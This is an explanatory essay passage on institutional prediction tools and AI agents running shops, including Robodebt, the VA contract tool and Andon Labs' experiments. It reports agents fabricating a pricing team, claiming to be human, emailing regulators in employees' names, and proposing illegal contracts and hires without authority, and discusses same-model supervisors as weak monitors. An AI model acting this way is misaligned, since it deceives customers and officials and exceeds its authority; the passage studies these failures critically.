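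Buying houses also required Zillow to predict prices several months ahead, which the published estimate does not do. And owners could reject offers that were too low. Suppose two houses are each worth $300,000, and a model values one at $285,000 and the other at $315,000. Its average error is zero. But if the buyer offers those amounts and the owners know what their houses are worth, only the second owner will accept, and the buyer overpays by $15,000. A test on all houses would miss this problem because it would include the houses whose owners turn the offer down.

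In its November 2021 letter to shareholders, Zillow blamed the losses in its house-trading business on the difficulty of forecasting prices. It wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million in a single quarter, closed the business and announced that it would cut about a quarter of its staff. The letter does not show how much of the loss came from owners accepting only the generous offers. Zillow kept publishing its estimates of house values, which was reasonable because the failure of the trading business was not evidence that the estimates had become worse for their original purpose.

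### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Zillow lost its own money and saw the loss in its accounts within months. The Australian government made a comparable mistake with welfare payments in a scheme known as Robodebt, which used a simple rule and no machine learning. Other people bore the cost, and the scheme lasted for years.

The government compared the annual income employers reported to the tax office with the income welfare recipients reported each fortnight. A mismatch was a fair reason to ask questions. Under Robodebt, however, the government divided the annual figure by 26, treated the result as the person's actual income for each fortnight, and demanded repayment unless the person could prove otherwise.

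Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, A$13,000 in all, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The rule spreads the A$13,000 over the whole year, at A$500 a fortnight. By this calculation, the student hid A$6,500 during the 13 fortnights on benefits. The average is correct, but it isn't evidence of what the student earned in any particular fortnight. The rule works only for people with steady wages, and people whose work comes and goes are especially likely to need benefits for part of a year.

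Recipients and their lawyers exposed the fault. A tribunal member ruled in 2017 that an average could not prove a debt, but the government neither appealed nor stopped the scheme. It conceded the point in November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by a recipient, Deanna Amato. The government had wrongly taken A$721 million, according to AI as Normal Technology. In its 2023 report, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

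### The Veterans Affairs contract tool

Epic, Infinite Campus and Zillow had each tested their tools on something, but in March 2025 a software engineer wrote one for the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) with hardly any testing. The engineer, Sahil Lavingia, worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that Elon Musk then ran. His tool used a general-purpose language model to mark contracts as "munchable", meaning that the VA could cancel them. The VA runs 170 hospitals and has about 76,000 contracts with outside companies, and President Trump had ordered agencies to review their contracts within 30 days. ProPublica reported that Lavingia, who had no experience of health care or government, finished the first version on his second day in the job.

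The tool first extracted basic facts, such as a contract's value, and then judged whether the VA needed the contract. It read only the first 10,000 characters of each document, about 2,500 words. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. Finding a contract's value is a simple, checkable task, and the correct figures were already in public databases.

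The second step required a judgement about how hospitals work. Lavingia instructed the model to spare contracts that directly supported patient care, but ProPublica found that his instructions did not adequately define key terms. The tool marked internet service for VA offices as munchable because it was several steps removed from patients. It also marked a contract to maintain ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. The first step had produced no information about that contract, and the model treated it as administrative support. The tool marked more than 500 contracts on the grounds that VA staff could do the work themselves, although the VA had a hiring freeze.

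Lavingia used old models. A current one could process the whole contract and would probably read the amounts correctly, but it still couldn't tell from the contract whether a particular hospital had anyone to repair its lifts. ProPublica found that every clarification added in response to past errors dealt with contracts the tool had failed to mark, rather than ones it had marked wrongly.

The tool marked more than 2,000 contracts, and ProPublica confirmed that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of them. One was for maintaining a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. This overlap doesn't prove that the tool caused the cancellations. The VA said its experts and senior staff had reviewed every decision, and Lavingia said staff had corrected the wrong values. A letter published by the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs (2025) dates the start of the cancellations to soon after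 20 January, weeks before the tool existed.

The public learned how the tool worked because a source gave ProPublica the code and the list of marked contracts. ProPublica reported that Democratic staff of the Senate committee later identified 655 cancelled contracts and said the VA's lists were incomplete and full of errors. It also reported that two senators then asked the department's inspector general to investigate. Without a reliable list, outsiders cannot work out how many cancellations followed the tool's advice, or how many of those did harm.

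### Amsterdam's pilot and the hurricane forecasters

Amsterdam ran the kind of test that these institutions had skipped. The city wanted a model to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation, and it tried to make the model fair before using it. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment to Create Fair Welfare AI*, a 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, reports that in tests on past cases, an early version wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch people. The developers changed the weight of different cases in the training data, and this bias shrank.

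In 2023 Amsterdam tried the corrected model on about 1,600 new applications. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. The correction had looked successful on old files, so only a trial on new applications could have revealed the problem. The city dropped the model after spending about €500,000 on the project, but it had found the fault in a three-month trial rather than after years of accusations.

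Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center have a much easier outcome to measure. A forecast gives a storm's position at set times over the next few days, and forecasters can later check it against where the storm actually was. The centre can score every model this way on every storm and compare the results with its own official forecasts. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that the centre has used AI models since June 2025 and ranks Google DeepMind's among its best tools. Michael Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) reports that, up to 6 September of this year's season, DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths better than the official forecasts did, by up to 30% for positions five days ahead.

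People still issue the official forecast. The model's record is a good reason for them to rely heavily on it when they predict a storm's path, but that record doesn't test the warnings issued with the forecast, because the distance between the predicted and actual paths doesn't show whether a town was right to evacuate.

Quick, clear outcomes help in judging a tool only if someone collects them. *AI as Normal Technology* describes a tool that Toronto used to predict when its public beaches were safe for swimming. The developer claimed an accuracy of over 90%, but the beaches stayed open on most days when the water was unsafe. The city could have learned this from water samples, but officials never checked the tool's performance over the summer.

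### What case reports and incident databases can show

None of this shows how often prediction tools fail, because nobody has a full count of the failures or of the tools in use. Journalists have little reason to write about a tool that works. They also miss many failures, because a patient whose sepsis was missed by an alert system will probably never learn that the hospital used one. Robodebt was far easier to discover because it sent letters to its victims.

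AI as Normal Technology calls failure "the default state of affairs" for risk prediction tools and cites a few well-known disasters. Its explanations are plausible, but examples chosen because they failed can't show how often such tools fail. A lack of reported failures isn't evidence of success either. Before 2021, a search for published failures of Epic's model would have found little, although hundreds of hospitals were using it.

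Even with a complete list of tools, researchers would still have to decide what counts as a failure. Epic's revised model ranks patients well, but most of its alerts are false alarms. Nevada's score directs more money to children who are struggling at school, but takes it from schools that have helped poor children succeed. Two careful researchers could classify either case differently and calculate different failure rates from the same records.

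Incident databases collect reports of harm from AI systems, usually from the press. Raji and colleagues began with a repository of more than 800 cases, which journalism professionals had helped to compile, and kept 283 in which a failure of the technology had caused the reported harm. The repository contained only incidents and controversies, so the 35% that they kept is not a failure rate for AI systems. The databases also repeat and sometimes add to the errors in their sources. A report on the VA tool in the AI Incident Database dates Lavingia's arrival at DOGE to March 2023, two years too early.

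Calculating a real failure rate would require someone to register tools when institutions adopt them, define failure in advance and follow up every tool. The research on Epic's revised model comes closest, since Epic has counted the organisations using it and Wong and colleagues tested it in the same way at four health systems. But those were large systems that were able and willing to test the model, and hospitals without researchers to do this may get worse results.

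Incident databases are more useful for finding out what can go wrong than how likely it is. By comparing many cases, Raji and colleagues found that faults such as bad records, missing appeals and exaggerated sales claims recur in unrelated fields. Before the benefit office lets its tool flag fraud, its manager could look up earlier fraud-detection tools and find Michigan's MIDAS system, which falsely accused more than 20,000 people of cheating on unemployment benefit. The manager would then have good reason to count false accusations in a trial before the office sends any letters.

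## What happens when AI agents run a whole operation, and does dividing the work help?

Epic's alert and Nevada's score each gave people a number to act on. An agent takes the actions itself, so a manager could in principle have one run a whole benefit office, including its claims, letters, staff rota and budget. The nearest evidence on how that might go comes from small shops. Since 2025 Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, has let language models run vending machines, a boutique and a café. A shop is simpler than a benefit office because profit is a fairly clear measure of success, but whoever runs it still has to weigh requests against a budget, apply rules to staff and notice when a plan is illegal.

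### Project Vend's first month

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a report from June 2025, describes a trial in which Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payments. The two companies named the agent Claudius and told it to make a profit.

Claudius could search the web, set prices and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. It could also email Andon's staff, who restocked the fridge and, without the agent knowing, acted as the wholesalers. The shop's full history would not fit in the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once, so the agent had to write notes and look them up later.

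Claudius did many of the individual tasks adequately. It quickly found two suppliers when a customer asked for a Dutch chocolate milk, and it refused to help with orders for harmful substances. But Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a shop. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind. It quoted prices for tungsten cubes without checking what they cost, and sold them at a loss. An employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when 99% of the customers were staff. The agent agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

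The shop lost money. Anthropic blamed many of the agent's commercial mistakes on poor tools and instructions, and suggested that the model's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree to requests. The customers worked at an AI company and enjoyed tricking the agent, so an ordinary shop would probably have lost less. At one point the agent also claimed to be a person and promised to deliver goods wearing a blue blazer, and Anthropic does not know what caused this.

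Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines at AI companies and similar firms, run by AI agents using six different models. The machines sold more than $14,000 of goods in total, but none of the agents made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from Andon's staff. One agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the credit.

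When another agent was asked who made sure that prices were fair, it described a pricing team that reviewed every change, and gave four names. The team did not exist. This mistake cost nothing, but it would be more serious in an institution. A claimant who asked the benefit office who had checked a refusal could get the same kind of answer and would have no easy way to find out it was false.

### Procedures and an AI chief executive

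Anthropic's December report on the second phase, *Project Vend* (2025), describes a shop that did much better. Claudius ran first on Claude Sonnet 4 and then on Sonnet 4.5. It now had customer records, a stock list showing what each item had cost, a browser for comparing suppliers and a way to collect payment before ordering, but it still could not buy anything without a human.

Anthropic also added two agents. Clothius designed and ordered custom merchandise such as T-shirts. Seymour Cash, the chief executive, set sales targets, and financial decisions required its approval. Weeks with losses largely disappeared, and the business opened branches in Anthropic's New York and London offices.

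According to Anthropic, one of the most effective changes was a simple procedure: instructing Claudius to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. Its quotes became higher and its estimated waits longer, but both were more realistic. Anthropic compares this to bureaucracy, in which checklists preserve what an organisation has learned from earlier mistakes. It also considers Clothius a success, partly because the clear division of work let Claudius concentrate on food and drink.

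The chief executive, Cash, was much less useful. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many. Some of those requests may have been reasonable, so the ratio alone does not prove bad judgement. The growth in refunds is stronger evidence, because a refund, like a store credit, gives up the whole price of an item, while a discount gives up only part. Anthropic suspects that the business made money in spite of Cash.

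None of these changes was tested separately. Anthropic altered the model, tools, instructions and staffing over the same months, while customers grew tired of pressing for discounts and Andon bought a laser machine that made the metal cubes easier to sell at a profit. The verdict on procedures is therefore the opinion of people who watched the shop closely, and nobody measured the effect of procedures on their own.

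The procedures did not cover every situation. In one incident, an engineer asked whether the shop would agree in advance on a price for a large amount of onions in January. Cash praised the idea and drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, under which one side would pay the other the difference if the market price moved. The United States has banned such contracts for onions since 1958. Neither agent mentioned the ban, and Cash cancelled the plan only after another employee pointed it out.

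In the second incident, an employee told Claudius that people were stealing from the fridge. The agent asked that employee to become its security officer for $10 an hour, which is well below California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to hire anyone. When another employee pointed out both problems, Claudius replied that the offer would have needed the chief executive's approval anyway. However, Cash, the chief executive, had readily approved the onions.

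Claudius had a browser and could have looked up either law, but no procedure required it to. The price check existed because prices had gone wrong in the first phase. Nobody had thought to write a procedure for onion contracts, and an office that relies on checklists will have the same gap whenever a new kind of problem arises.

### Andon Market

The next experiment gave an agent more money and human staff. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Andon signed a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop at $7,500 a month and gave an agent named Luna $100,000 and a company card. Luna chose the stock, set the prices, interviewed applicants by phone and organised the shifts. The shop, Andon Market, opened in April 2026. Andon itself employs the staff and guarantees their pay, so "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", according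 to a company statement quoted by Fortune (2026).

After five months the bank balance had fallen by about $38,800, to the $61,186 reported in NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports a loss of $62,000, but that figure appears to be the remaining balance. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports revenue of about $20,000 and a similar bill for using Anthropic's models.

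The real loss is probably larger than the fall in the balance. If $20,000 came in and the balance fell by $38,800, about $59,000 went out. Five months' rent would account for $37,500 of that, and Good Morning America reported that Luna spent around $15,000 on stock in the early weeks. The remaining $6,000 or so could not have paid for the AI, let alone the wages of two or three people, so Andon must have paid some of these costs from other funds.

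Luna, an AI agent managing a shop, charged $48 for a book that normally sells for $25. It also handled every payment, and the shop had no arrangement for when it was unavailable. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* describes two doctors who tried to buy mugs there in June while Luna was offline. The employee in the shop could have completed the sale in a minute, but nobody had given staff permission to take payments. The doctors spent about two weeks exchanging emails with Luna, and the mugs arrived broken.

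Luna was a very lenient manager. 虎嗅网's *好想让AI 来取代我的老板，立刻，马上* (2026) reports that Luna and the agent at Andon's café approved all 26 requests for time off they received. One employee wanted to attend a friend's graduation the next day, and no colleague could cover the shift. The employee was willing to work instead, but Luna insisted that they take the day off, and the shop stayed shut. Another employee asked to work every day in May to save for a car. Luna agreed, although working so many days in a row broke local labour law, and Andon's researchers had to reverse the decision.

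An agent that grants every request makes exceptions for anyone who asks, unlike Lipsky's hospital doctors, who used their discretion to stretch a rule for patients who needed care. If such an agent set the order of the benefit office's queue, claimants who wrote every day would move up, and a tenant too frightened or ill to write would wait longer.

### The attendance policy

Luna also failed to apply rules it had written. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that Luna produced a staff handbook six days before it hired anyone. Under the handbook, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal warning, and further lateness dismissal. One employee then came late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna recorded six of these late arrivals and let the other 11 pass.

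The handbook had dropped out of the information Luna was using, and months passed before Andon's staff told the agent to search its memory for its policies and consider whether the employee was still suitable. According to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*, Luna first recommended a formal warning and recommended dismissal only after more prompting, which included being told that the employee had already had warnings. Reports conflict on whether that was true. The Next Web describes a series of warnings from Luna, while 虎嗅网 reports that it never issued a formal one. The handbook required a warning before dismissal, so Luna's recommendation relied on a person for a fact that should have been in its own records.

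Humans reviewed the recommendation and carried out the dismissal. Andon called it the first firing by an AI boss that it knew of. But in the post quoted by The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), Andon acknowledged that this was a single case in which it had to remind Luna to act. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Luna then recommended a replacement who had missed the first interview.

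News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Andon replayed the dismissal with seven leading models to see whether another model would have behaved differently from Luna, which had been running on Claude Opus 4.8. Andon announced that most models would have made the same decision. It also simulated the hiring decision, and over 21 runs, about two-thirds of the models treated the replacement candidate's muddled CV as a sign of wide experience.

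These replays are useful evidence that the recommendation was not a quirk of one model. But they test what a model recommends once someone has shown it the attendance record, and Luna's main failure came earlier, when it let months of lateness go by. A newer model did not fix that. In July, when Luna was running on Claude Fable 5, an employee who had said they would be half an hour late opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna logged this as "no issue".

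### The Stockholm café

Andon's café in Stockholm opened in mid-April 2026 under an agent named Mona, which at first used Google's Gemini. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) puts its revenue for the first two weeks at 44,000 kronor, about $4,700, whereas Luna had sold only $2,000 of goods in the San Francisco shop's early weeks. Mona also obtained permits, opened accounts with wholesalers and hired two baristas.

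The early revenue was less solid than it looked. One customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry carry its name. If the total includes these two deals, they made up more than a quarter of it. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that by 12 May sales had reached only $5,700, and the shop had spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget.

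Mona's purchases were odd as well as expensive. It ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff and 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes a post by Andon saying that Mona bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes when the fresh ones for the sandwiches kept spoiling. Andon attributes the repeated orders to earlier ones dropping out of the context window, which left Mona with no record of them in view. Mona also sent emails to city regulators in the names of two employees. These emails deserve more attention than the purchases, because an official who reads one will assume that a person has taken responsibility for what it says.

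*Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many of those days the fees for running the model equalled or exceeded the takings. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI* describes one likely cause. In the summer Mona stopped ordering pastries and other fresh food because the café was throwing away unsold pastries. A barista reported that groups came in at lunchtime, found nothing to eat and left. Andon had moved Mona to a newer OpenAI model by then, but the display case was still empty.

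This is the selective labels problem again. The café's records included every pastry it threw away, but they could not include sales lost when customers walked out. An agent that relied only on those records would see waste fall to zero without being able to tell how many sales were lost as a result.

### No human shopkeeper for comparison

Nobody ran a similar shop with a human manager, so we can't tell from these losses whether the agents did worse than people would have. Andon Market took in about $4,000 a month, and its rent was $7,500. Many human owners would have lost money there too, especially in the first few months, and Andon says it never expected a profit. Barmann regards the shop as a marketing tool for the company, and a shop that attracts visitors because an AI runs it may not have ordinary customers.

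Andon has an interest in the results, but it is not obvious which way this would bias them. Y Combinator, which invested in the start-up, says in its profile *Andon Labs* that the company aims for autonomous organisations without humans in the loop. That would be a motive to make agents look capable, but odd failures bring publicity. Staff also stepped in when they thought it necessary, so the published results are for agents that had some human help.

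The age of the models also limits this evidence. Developers have long since replaced the ones behind Claudius, and even Fable 5 is no longer Anthropic's best. A single mistake, such as the staff discount, is therefore a poor guide to what a current agent would do. Failures that recurred in different places under different models are more informative. The agents agreed to too much, lost track of their own rules and records, and seldom dealt with a slowly developing problem until a person raised it. Axel Backlund, one of Andon's founders, told Good Morning America that Luna could do all the tasks individually but might lack something more strategic. This fits the benchmark results on office work, where models did better on clearly defined tasks than on those that needed judgement.

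A fairer experiment would give a human and an agent similar shops and equal budgets, and charge the agent's shop for every hour someone spent rescuing it. Even a few such pairs would be more informative than another year of anecdotes from a single shop.

### Why a copy of the same model is a weak supervisor

Seymour Cash failed in a way that matters well beyond vending machines, because adding a second AI to check the first is an obvious way to make a system safer. Suppose the benefit office uses a model that wrongly refuses 100 of every 1,000 claims. It adds a reviewer model that catches 90% of wrong refusals in a test on typical mistakes. The number of wrong refusals that get through depends on how the two models' errors are related:

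wrong refusals sent = wrong refusals made × share of those that the reviewer also misses

If the reviewer misses 10% of the first model's mistakes, ten of the 100 wrong refusals go out. If it misses 60%, because the same confusing payslips mislead both models, 60 go out. If it makes all the same mistakes, all 100 go out, and the office gains only a second approval on the file. The reviewer's score in the original test is 90% in all three cases. To find out which case applies, the office has to test the reviewer on mistakes the first model has made.

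Anthropic attributes Cash's weaknesses to this kind of overlap, since Cash and Claudius used the same underlying model. Cash refused more than 100 requests, so its different role and instructions had some effect, and the two agents' blind spots were not identical. But both were too eager to please, which was the fault Cash was supposed to correct, and both missed the problem with the onions.

Buying the reviewer from another company might help, but Andon's replays are a reason to test this before relying on it. If most leading models recommend the same dismissal and read a muddled CV the same way, they may share other tendencies too. Their agreement doesn't mean they are wrong, and the dismissal may have been right.

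The information a supervisor can see probably matters as much as which model it uses. The price check worked because it sent Claudius to a supplier's website, a source independent of the agent's own opinion. A chief executive that hears about a deal mainly from the agent proposing it has no such source. Andon had a similar problem with the agents monitoring its vending machines. To save money, it showed them only short stretches of conversation, so they often couldn't tell whether a statement was true. A reviewer in the benefit office would therefore need the payslip as well as the first model's summary of it.

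### Drexler's case for separate services

Anthropic divided the work to fix the problems at one shop. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had already proposed dividing work as a general approach to advanced AI in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Much writing about AI risk had assumed that the most capable system would be a single agent that could do almost anything and would pursue its own goals over a long time. Drexler argued that developers can get those abilities without building such an agent.

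Drexler argued that people usually want a particular result from AI, such as a translation or the design of a part. A developer can supply each one through a service, a system that delivers a bounded result using bounded resources and time. Some services would help develop new ones, so the whole collection, which he called comprehensive AI services, could come to cover any task that a general agent could do, though no single service would have general goals.

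Drexler thought this arrangement would be safer. A service that finishes its task and stops has little use for money or influence beyond the task. People decide which services to combine and for what purpose, so they still choose the aims. Services can also check one another, and designers can make collusion hard by giving them different training, knowledge and jobs. By that standard, Cash was a badly designed check because it was a copy of the agent it supervised.

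In the benefit office, one service might read payslips, another calculate the entitlement and a third draft the letter, while a person decided the order of the queue. Each service would have a scope narrow enough for the office to test properly. An agent that runs everything is much harder to test, because its possible tasks have no clear limit.

### Gwern's reply that agents win

The best-known argument against relying on bounded tools is Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), which predates Drexler's report. Branwen was answering an earlier proposal that AI systems should only give advice and leave the actions to people, but much of the argument also applies to Drexler's services.

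An AI tool has to wait while a person reads its output and decides what to do, which is slow and costs wages. A company that lets its system act directly will move faster and spend less, so competitors will feel pressure to do the same. An agent can also choose which data to collect, which calculation to run next and when to stop, and it can learn from the results. A tool that only processes what people give it can't do this. Gwern concluded that even someone who only wants good predictions will get better ones from an agent.

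Drexler has a reasonable answer to the second part, because a service can act as an agent within a bounded task. When it looks for a supplier, for example, it can choose its own searches and still stop once it has found one. His answer to the economic part is weaker. Even if people could meet every need with separate services, they may not do so if a company can earn more by removing the boundaries.

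Much depends on whether each part of the work can be done without information about the rest. Designing T-shirts needs little information about crisps, so Clothius lost almost nothing by working separately. In a café, whether to order pastries depends on waste, lunchtime visitors and what else is for sale, so a purchasing service that received only the waste figures would make Mona's mistake every time. A single agent with all the information could have an advantage in this kind of work, though Mona was responsible for the whole café and still made the mistake.

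The shops provide a little evidence on both sides. Claudius seems to have improved when it could use a browser to collect its own information, which Gwern would expect. A human still controlled every purchase at the time, as Drexler would recommend. A café whose AI fees can exceed its takings doesn't yet support the economic argument. But two unprofitable businesses can't refute Gwern's claim, which is about what competition does as agents become better and cheaper.

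Lukas Petersson, Andon's other founder, welcomes Luna's kindness to staff. More worryingly, etailment reports him as saying that more ruthless models made more profit in tests. If owners choose models by their profits, competition could make the models less lenient without making them better at judging when leniency is right. Andon's Y Combinator profile already describes safety from humans in the loop as "a mirage", so at least one company is preparing for the future that Gwern predicted.

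### Failures between services

A different objection is that a combination of services can fail even when each one works as designed. Suppose the benefit office's first service leaves the income field blank when it can't read a payslip. The second, as instructed, treats a blank as a missing document. The third sends a refusal to anyone with a missing document. A tenant who sent a blurred photograph of a payslip would lose rent money, even though each service would pass its own test.

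Project Vend produced failures that would not have appeared in a test that put pricing questions to one agent at a time. Anthropic's staff sometimes found in the morning that the agents Cash and Claudius had been exchanging messages all night about "eternal transcendence". Andon also saw several models use more extreme language as they responded to one another. In the worst cases, the agents treated ordinary delays as emergencies and stopped using their tools efficiently.

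Dividing the work also creates roles that someone can impersonate. During a vote on what to call the chief executive, employees persuaded Claudius that a colleague named Mihir had been elected to the job, and the people running the project had to take back control. A shop with a single agent has no chief executive to replace. By contrast, over several months in one of Andon's deployments, no agent tried to overrule or get round a decision by its AI chief executive. This obedience is reassuring, but it also means that no agent below the chief executive would have corrected a bad decision.

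The shop does not fairly test Drexler's proposal. Claudius, Cash and Clothius were general-purpose models with different instructions and tools, whereas Drexler proposed systems developed for particular tasks. Anthropic also did not run the second-phase shop with a single agent that had the same model, tools and procedures, so the improvement may have come more from the stock list that showed costs than from dividing the work.

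Andon could run the missing comparison fairly cheaply, because it already tests models on a simulated vending business, Vending-Bench. The same model could run hundreds of simulated shops in four arrangements: alone, with a copy of itself as supervisor, with a different model as supervisor, and with separate agents for buying and selling. Researchers would record profits, how many bad deals each arrangement stopped, and how many failures arose only from the way the agents interacted. The simulation would need to include some illegal offers and dishonest customers, because without them the supervisor would have little to do.

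A benefit office considering separate services could run a smaller test of its own. It would send invented claims through the whole chain, from the photograph to the letter. The claims would include blurred payslips, contradictory dates and a claimant who says a manager has already approved the payment.

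## Can a system tell which cases it should not decide?

The benefit office's system would not need to be right about every claim if it could pick out the ones it was likely to get wrong and pass them to a clerk, which researchers call deferral. Statistical methods can catch many of the claims where the system's answer is uncertain, and some that look unlike anything in its tests, but not an ordinary-looking claim that raises a question nobody built the system to address.

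### Chow's rule

The standard rule for deferral, which Chow published in 1970, compares two costs. If p is the probability that the system's answer is right, an automatic decision has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of an error. The system should decide only when this is lower than the cost of a review, which is when:

p > 1 − (cost of a review / cost of an error)

Suppose a wrong decision costs 1,000, including the harm to the tenant and the office's own expenses, and a clerk's review costs 50. The threshold is then 1 − 50/1,000, or 95%. If the system is 99% likely to be right about a claim, letting the system decide has an expected cost of 10, which is less than the cost of a review. At 90%, the expected cost is 100, so a clerk should take the claim. This calculation assumes that the clerk is always right, so a deferred claim costs only 50.

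The office has to choose the figure of 1,000 itself, because that figure is a judgment about how bad a wrong refusal is. The office may also want different figures for different mistakes. If a wrong payment costs only 200, because the office can recover most of the money, the threshold for paying a claim falls to 75%, while the threshold for refusing one stays at 95%.

Chow's rule does not need a very precise probability because, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, it matters only whether the probability is above or below the threshold. A system that reports 96% when the truth is 99% still makes the right choice if both figures are on the same side. The rule fails when the error puts the estimate on the wrong side of the threshold.

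### Overconfidence on unfamiliar claims

Suppose the office's system is well calibrated on scanned documents, meaning its confidence scores match how often it is right. On claimants' phone photographs, however, it reports 97% confidence but is right only about 70% of the time. At 97%, the expected cost of an automatic decision is 30, less than the 50 a review costs, so the system decides these cases itself. At 70%, the expected cost is 300, six times the cost of a review.

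An overall check could easily miss this. If 900 of 1,000 such claims are scans and 100 are photographs, the system gets 873 of the scans and 70 of the photographs right. Its overall accuracy is 94.3%, which looks like a small drop from 97%. The office would see the problem only if it checked the photographs separately.

Pampari (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, found that very small changes in the inputs could destroy calibration. The usual fix is to rescale a model's scores until they match its results on a set of checked cases, but Ovadia, Nado and Dillon (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, found that this falls short once the cases change. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports the same problem in recent models that classify satellite images. On cloudy images, the average gap between one model's confidence and its accuracy was 0.400 before rescaling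 and 0.403 after it. The researchers had fitted the correction on clear images, which contained no information about the effect of cloud. A different kind of classifier roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud, but none of the three methods they tried solved the problem.

Another approach is to detect unfamiliar inputs and defer them whatever their score. Many detectors flag a case if the model's prediction is uncertain, or if its internal description of the case is far from those of the training cases. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that neither measures unfamiliarity. A model's prediction can be uncertain for an ordinary claim because the evidence is evenly balanced, and a model can misread a new kind of document with high confidence. They found that larger models and more data did not remove this mismatch.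 For changes the office already knows about, a cruder check is more dependable, such as having the software send any file that came from a phone to a clerk.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of possible answers, and guarantees how often the set will include the right one. Suppose the office's system can recommend paying a claim in full, reducing it or refusing it, and the office wants the set to include the right answer at least 90% of the time. The office takes 99 past claims with known answers, called the calibration set. It scores each claim as one minus the probability the system gave to the right answer, so a high score means that probability was low. It then takes the 90th lowest score as the cut-off.

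If the cut-off is 0.8, the set for a new claim contains every answer the system gives a probability of at least 20%. If the system gives full payment 95%, the set contains only that answer, and the office might let the system decide the claim. If it gives full payment 55% and a reduction 40%, the set contains both, so a clerk decides.

The guarantee holds even if the system is poor, although a poor system will produce larger sets. *Conformal Prediction for Causal Effects of Continuous Treatments* (2024) sets out the argument, which is based on ranks. If the new claim comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks when all the scores are put in order, so it has a 90% chance of being no higher than the cut-off.

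The 90% guarantee is an average over all claims, so it may not hold for every group of claimants. If a fifth of claimants do casual work, the sets could include the right answer for 95% of the others and only 70% of the casual workers, and the average would still be 90%. The guarantee also does not apply to the single-answer claims alone, which are the ones the office wants to automate. Suppose 500 of 1,000 claims get all three answers and 500 get one. A set with all three answers always includes the right one, so all 100 permitted misses could fall among the other 500 claims, and the system would get a fifth of the claims it decided wrong.

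The rank argument also fails if new claims do not resemble the calibration claims. Photographs may produce worse scores than the old scans did, and coverage could then fall well below 90% even though the sets look the same. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) note that such departures are common in practice, and they reduce the damage from gradual change by giving recent cases more weight. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows how to restore the full guarantee, but only if the institution can estimate how the mix of cases has changed. For sudden changes of an unknown kind, *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a version that keeps adjusting, but it guarantees the right coverage only on average over a long run of cases, which would be of little benefit to a tenant whose claim arrived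 just after the change.

### Learning to defer

Clerks make mistakes too, so a deferred claim costs more than the 50 for the clerk's time. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), the cost of consulting an expert is a fee plus the cost of the expert's own errors. With the office's figures, three kinds of claim might look like this:

| Claim | System right | Clerk right | Expected cost if the system decides | Expected cost if a clerk decides |
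|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred payslip | 70% | 95% | 300 | 100 |
| A year of irregular earnings | 90% | 80% | 100 | 250 |
| Regular wages, clear scans | 97% | 98% | 30 | 70 |

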